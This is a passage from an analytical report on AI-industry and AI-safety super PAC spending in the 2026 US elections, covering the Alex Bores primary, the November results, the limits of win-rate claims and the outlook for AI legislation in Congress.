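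Some higher figures include other groups' money. The day before the primary, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reported more than $15 million, but that covered AI money both for and against Bores. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs that supported Bores because of AI safety. One of them, Dream NYC, had spent more than $1.7 million, much of it from an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both worked on safety. Transformer reported a watchdog group's warning that Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign might amount to illegal coordination. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores.

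This support made it easier for Bores's opponents to portray him as an industry candidate. Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", Newsday (2026) reported. Bores replied that the fight was between two ideologies, not two companies.

### Who won in Manhattan?

Lasher beat Bores by 39.1 per cent to 35 per cent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". His policies were close to Bores's. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. Defending Our Values takes no position on such a moratorium.

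Leading the Future had set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. It is unclear how much its advertisements contributed, because Lasher also had the support of Nadler and Hochul, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that his group would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework.

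Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI-safety group Encode AI, took that silence as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores did gain support, but a backlash may not have been the main reason. He was still at 11 per cent in two of the three March polls, after nearly $2 million of attacks. Most of the money supporting him came after that, and $19 million of advertising in his favour could explain much of the rise.

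The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's strategy, which relied on voters' indifference to crypto, did not work for AI. Piper wrote that Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI and that Bores had gained support after the industry attacked him. The Blue Rose ranking suggests that most voters did not yet care intensely about AI, but Manhattan Democrats had heard about it for months from both sides.

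Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". Either man would have brought views on AI policy that suited the network, so it did not need to spend $13.2 million on Bores to get a sympathetic representative. It spent the money to show that it would protect a politician whom the industry attacked, but Bores lost. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation.

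A lawmaker who writes an AI safety bill can now expect powerful enemies, but also enough help to compete with them. The Verge called the contest a draw, in an article reposted as *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). That seems fair on the question of whether other lawmakers will be deterred from writing such bills. Leading the Future spent $8 million but gained very little on policy, because the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

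### Criticism of the choice of candidates

In a comment on Transformer's article about the network's donors, critics who shared Public First's goals accused it of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. They also said it was alienating potential allies on the left by spending in divisive Democratic primaries.

Apart from its support for Bores, the network spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. Overall, it spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed, but about $2.4 million of the Democratic total supported candidates other than Bores.

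The charge of weak commitments fits some of these Republicans better than others. By mid-March, the network had spent about $234,000 backing Alex Mealer in a Houston-area district. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules with safeguards, and she also hoped to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", which is close to what Leading the Future wants. The charge fits Maloy poorly, because she had resisted federal preemption and Lyman was running to her right.

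Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and took over his seat when he resigned in 2023. Lyman said the spending in her race made him wonder whether Stewart was "still really controlling that seat". Stewart answered that she had gone through the same interview as everyone else. The group said it backed her because she had "worked the issue" and shown leadership among Republicans in Congress.

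Public First might answer the broader criticism in a similar way. Republicans led both attempts at preemption in 2025, so a Republican who can persuade colleagues may help the network more than another Democrat who already agrees with it. The $15 million project for conservatives that Baeza Garcia reported fits this reasoning. But the reasoning holds only if the chosen Republicans oppose preemption, and Mealer's statement gave little sign that she would.

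On the left, the anger centred on Foushee's primary. Her challenger, county commissioner Nida Allam, supported Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. Hundreds of residents were fighting a large data centre planned near the town of Apex and asked the candidates to refuse the industry's super PAC money. Allam had much more outside support than Foushee until Jobs and Democracy PAC began advertising for Foushee in about the last ten days. Dayen (2026) noted that Public First was also running advertisements for Josh Gottheimer, who, like Foushee, co-chaired the Democrats' AI commission. Two of the three people leading the party's work on AI rules were benefiting from a group that an AI company had helped fund.

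Allam attacked Foushee's ties to AI and the defence industry in her closing advertisement, according to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*, but Foushee won. Afterwards, *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) compared the AI super PACs to the pro-Israel lobby and treated Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of the same industry campaign. Usamah Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, a progressive group that had backed Allam, so he was not neutral. But his complaint shows how little the distinction between the two networks meant to voters whose main worry about AI was a nearby data centre. It also suggests that the spending hurt Public First politically, because Sanders had been part of the coalition that defeated preemption in December 2025, and three months later Public First was spending $1.6 million to defeat a candidate he had endorsed.

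## What happened in November, and did the money make a difference?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Bloomberg reported on 7 November that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates had won. Leading the Future lost the only expensive race it had entered in the autumn. There is little sign that Public First's money decided any seat in November. It may have done more to discourage the industry from attacking candidates, although public anger about AI could explain that too.

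The Democratic victory was unusually large. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

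### What the spending figures include

Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, according to Bloomberg. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put total spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million. If both figures measured the same thing, the other groups would have spent less than $16 million combined, but Leading the Future alone spent more than that on the Bores race and the general election.

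White's figure covers independent expenditures that super PACs reported to the FEC, in contests for 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's share was about $24 million, made up of the $23.3 million that Citation Needed lists by candidate and about $600,000 spent later against a Colorado congressman. The other $39 million or so of Public First's total must have gone to work outside White's count, probably including the nonprofit's lobbying, polling, issue advertisements and staff, and any spending on state races.

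If the $63 million figure is accurate, it also matters for the nonprofit's tax status. The $24.3 million that Public First Action had given its super PACs by the autumn would be about two-fifths of the network's spending, which is below the usual limit of half unless the group also spent heavily on state campaigns.

Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. AI super PACs accounted for about 2 per cent of that, and Public First's super PACs for less than 1 per cent.

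### Colorado, Alabama, Nebraska and South Carolina

Four races show how differently the networks spent their money. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the other sums come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
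| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |

Colorado was Public First's clearest success, because Evans was a sitting congressman in a competitive district. But Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who beat him, had received more help from another group that favours AI regulation. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 on him in the primary. Evans was also one of many House Republicans who lost their seats that night.

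In Alabama, Public First had spent its money on the primary, and Marques won the nomination. He then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the district's new boundaries favoured Republicans. Crypto groups had also spent more than $200,000 to help Marques.

Ricketts had an unexpectedly hard race against an independent, Dan Osborn. Public First had supported Ricketts only in the primary. In the autumn the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about fifty times what Public First had spent, so it is much more likely to have helped. Ricketts was also a target of the backlash against technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) includes an advertisement that attacked him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

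Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Democrats had long considered unwinnable. White gives a lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million across her primary runoff and the general election. By either count, it was several times what Public First spent in any of the other three races.

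### Other groups that wanted AI rules

Public First was one of several groups spending on AI regulation, and the press often credited them together. An analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put spending by AI-safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. That total included donations from researchers at AI companies and money from Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers.

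Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina's 1st District. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 supporting her in the primary, and one advertisement attacked her for accepting an AI super PAC's support. The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat. Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

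Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, did much worse. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, and smaller amounts on Senate candidates in Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Hashim wrote that "safety PACs won big", which is true of Tomorrow Together but not of Public First, which had ten wins and seven losses.

### Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats

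Leading the Future had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of June, and Axios expected its biggest spending to come in the autumn. Instead it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reported that Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished the cycle with a little over $20 million in the bank.

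Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to Curi. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

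In October, Leading the Future said that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be "building a broad coalition for action". By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Spending on safe seats suits that goal, because their holders will be in Congress whichever party wins control. But the Fairshake method depends on frightening politicians, and spending on safe seats does not do that.

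Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of South Carolina, and of a year in which the industry's main network failed to defeat any prominent advocate of regulation in a general election. But it leaves out Public First's own losses. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

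### Why a win rate says little

Suppose a network supports 20 candidates. Sixteen are in safe seats, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and four are in toss-ups, each with a 50 per cent chance. Without any help, about 17 should win (16 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.5 = 17.2), which is a win rate of 86 per cent.

Suppose the network's advertisements work very well in the toss-ups and raise each candidate's chance to 60 per cent. The expected number of wins rises from 17.2 to 17.6, and the win rate to 88 per cent. Luck can easily change the total by one or two, so nobody could tell from the result whether the advertisements had worked. If the network had instead entered 20 toss-ups and its advertisements had worked equally well in each, it would expect to win only 12, or 60 per cent, but its money would have added two expected wins rather than 0.4.

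Fairshake's 2026 record shows the same pattern. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported the losing side. White defines competitive general elections as those independent forecasters rate as a toss-up or leaning to one party.

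The AI and crypto super PACs together entered 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and only 44 competitive ones, although they spent most of their money on the competitive ones. White thinks they enter the safe contests to reward loyal politicians and improve the PACs' win-loss record.

Public First's ten wins out of 17 are equally hard to interpret. The network may have made no difference to a win in a safe seat. Marques lost, but the network had already achieved what it paid for, his nomination. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how each candidate would have done without it, which the election results don't show.

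### What moved voters

The national swing to the Democrats is enough to explain most of the results. Evans, Marques and Graham, all Republicans, lost, although Public First had opposed Evans and supported Marques. Ricketts is the exception, and his opponent wasn't a Democrat. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, where the AI networks had spent little or nothing.

AI could still have contributed to the swing. The best evidence that it moved votes comes from local ballot measures, in which people vote on an issue without choosing a party. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 measures about data centres went against the data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that the anger behind those votes also helped Democrats win key races. But opposing a data centre in one's own town is different from supporting tests of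 frontier models, and Public First campaigned on safeguards, chips and children rather than construction.

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered, mainly because they asked different questions.

- A New York Times/Siena poll let voters name the single most important issue for their vote. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, compared with 22 per cent for the economy.
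- A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked for the most important problem facing the country, and 3 per cent chose AI.
- In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people said the same about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

These answers are compatible because many voters disliked what AI companies were doing, but hardly any chose a candidate mainly for that reason. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, think AI added to broader worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, which helped Democrats.

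Campaigns behaved as if talking about AI could win votes. Tech Oversight found advertisements about AI and holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024 it had found only two that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight supports regulation and writes as an ally of the Democrats, so it has an interest in the theme's success. But Hashim and colleagues reported on an analysis of advertising by topic that ranked technology and AI sixth in Democratic spending, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

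If the $60 million estimate is right, this advertising cost more than twice the total that Public First's super PACs reported to the FEC. AI would therefore have been a campaign subject even without the super PACs.

Hashim and colleagues quote Carson's reply to the polls, which is that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters", however few there are. Gun control and abortion have worked this way, because voters who care about one issue above all can decide a close race. AI may come to work this way too. But in 2026 fewer than 1 per cent of voters put AI first, even in the battleground states, so they could have changed the result only where the margin was tiny.

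### Did Public First matter in other ways?

The better argument for Public First is about how politicians and donors behaved, regardless of who won. The group had promised to protect lawmakers who supported safeguards. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he got involved because he feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had influenced most candidates' positions. Other donors also said they worried that industry spending would silence politicians. A candidate who knows that such donors exist has less reason to stay silent, even if none of them spends on the race.

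Leading the Future's behaviour fits this argument. It spent more than $8 million against Bores, but Public First and other groups spent more to defend him. It then avoided almost every contested race and did not attack any other supporter of AI regulation on a similar scale. Sledge suggested that the New York primary had forced the industry to step back. The fight also drew national attention to a state law that few people outside New York would otherwise have heard of. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs.

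But other things can explain the retreat. Anger over data centres and jobs grew through the summer and made AI money a liability for any candidate who accepted it. Brockman cancelled his gift partly because of pressure inside OpenAI. Leading the Future also held back in places where Public First was not active, which is easier to explain by the industry's unpopularity than by fear of one rival. And it could not have learned from Manhattan that attacks fail, because Bores lost there.

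Democrats who campaigned against technology companies had little need for protection either. Their own polling showed that the message was popular, and Leading the Future was not attacking them. Public First had also spent millions on Republicans in a year when voters were voting Republicans out. Industry groups complained before the vote that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. That complaint is hard to refute for most of Public First's wins.

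The two arguments are partly connected, since the fight between the networks may have made AI money more unpopular. Public First probably had very little effect on who won in November and some effect on how willing the industry was to attack. Nobody can say how large the second effect was without knowing what Leading the Future's donors and strategists discussed after June.

### Money and votes for the next Congress

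Public First may now have more money to spend than its larger rival. By its own figures, it has raised more than $100 million and spent about $63 million, which should leave it about $37 million, compared with a little over $20 million for Leading the Future. Some of what Public First has left may be Anthropic's money, which cannot go to campaigns. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, may also have undisclosed reserves.

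Democrats have said AI will be a priority in Congress, and some mentioned it in their victory speeches. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that a Democratic House would summon the heads of AI companies to testify. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks the new law could require testing and government approval of the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. Anthropic made similar demands in July.

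Such a bill would still need Republican votes. With 56 senators, Democrats would be four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign it. That gives Public First's work with Republicans some value even after so many of them lost. Ricketts is still in the Senate, but Public First praised him for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, and a senator can hold that view and still vote against safety rules for American companies.
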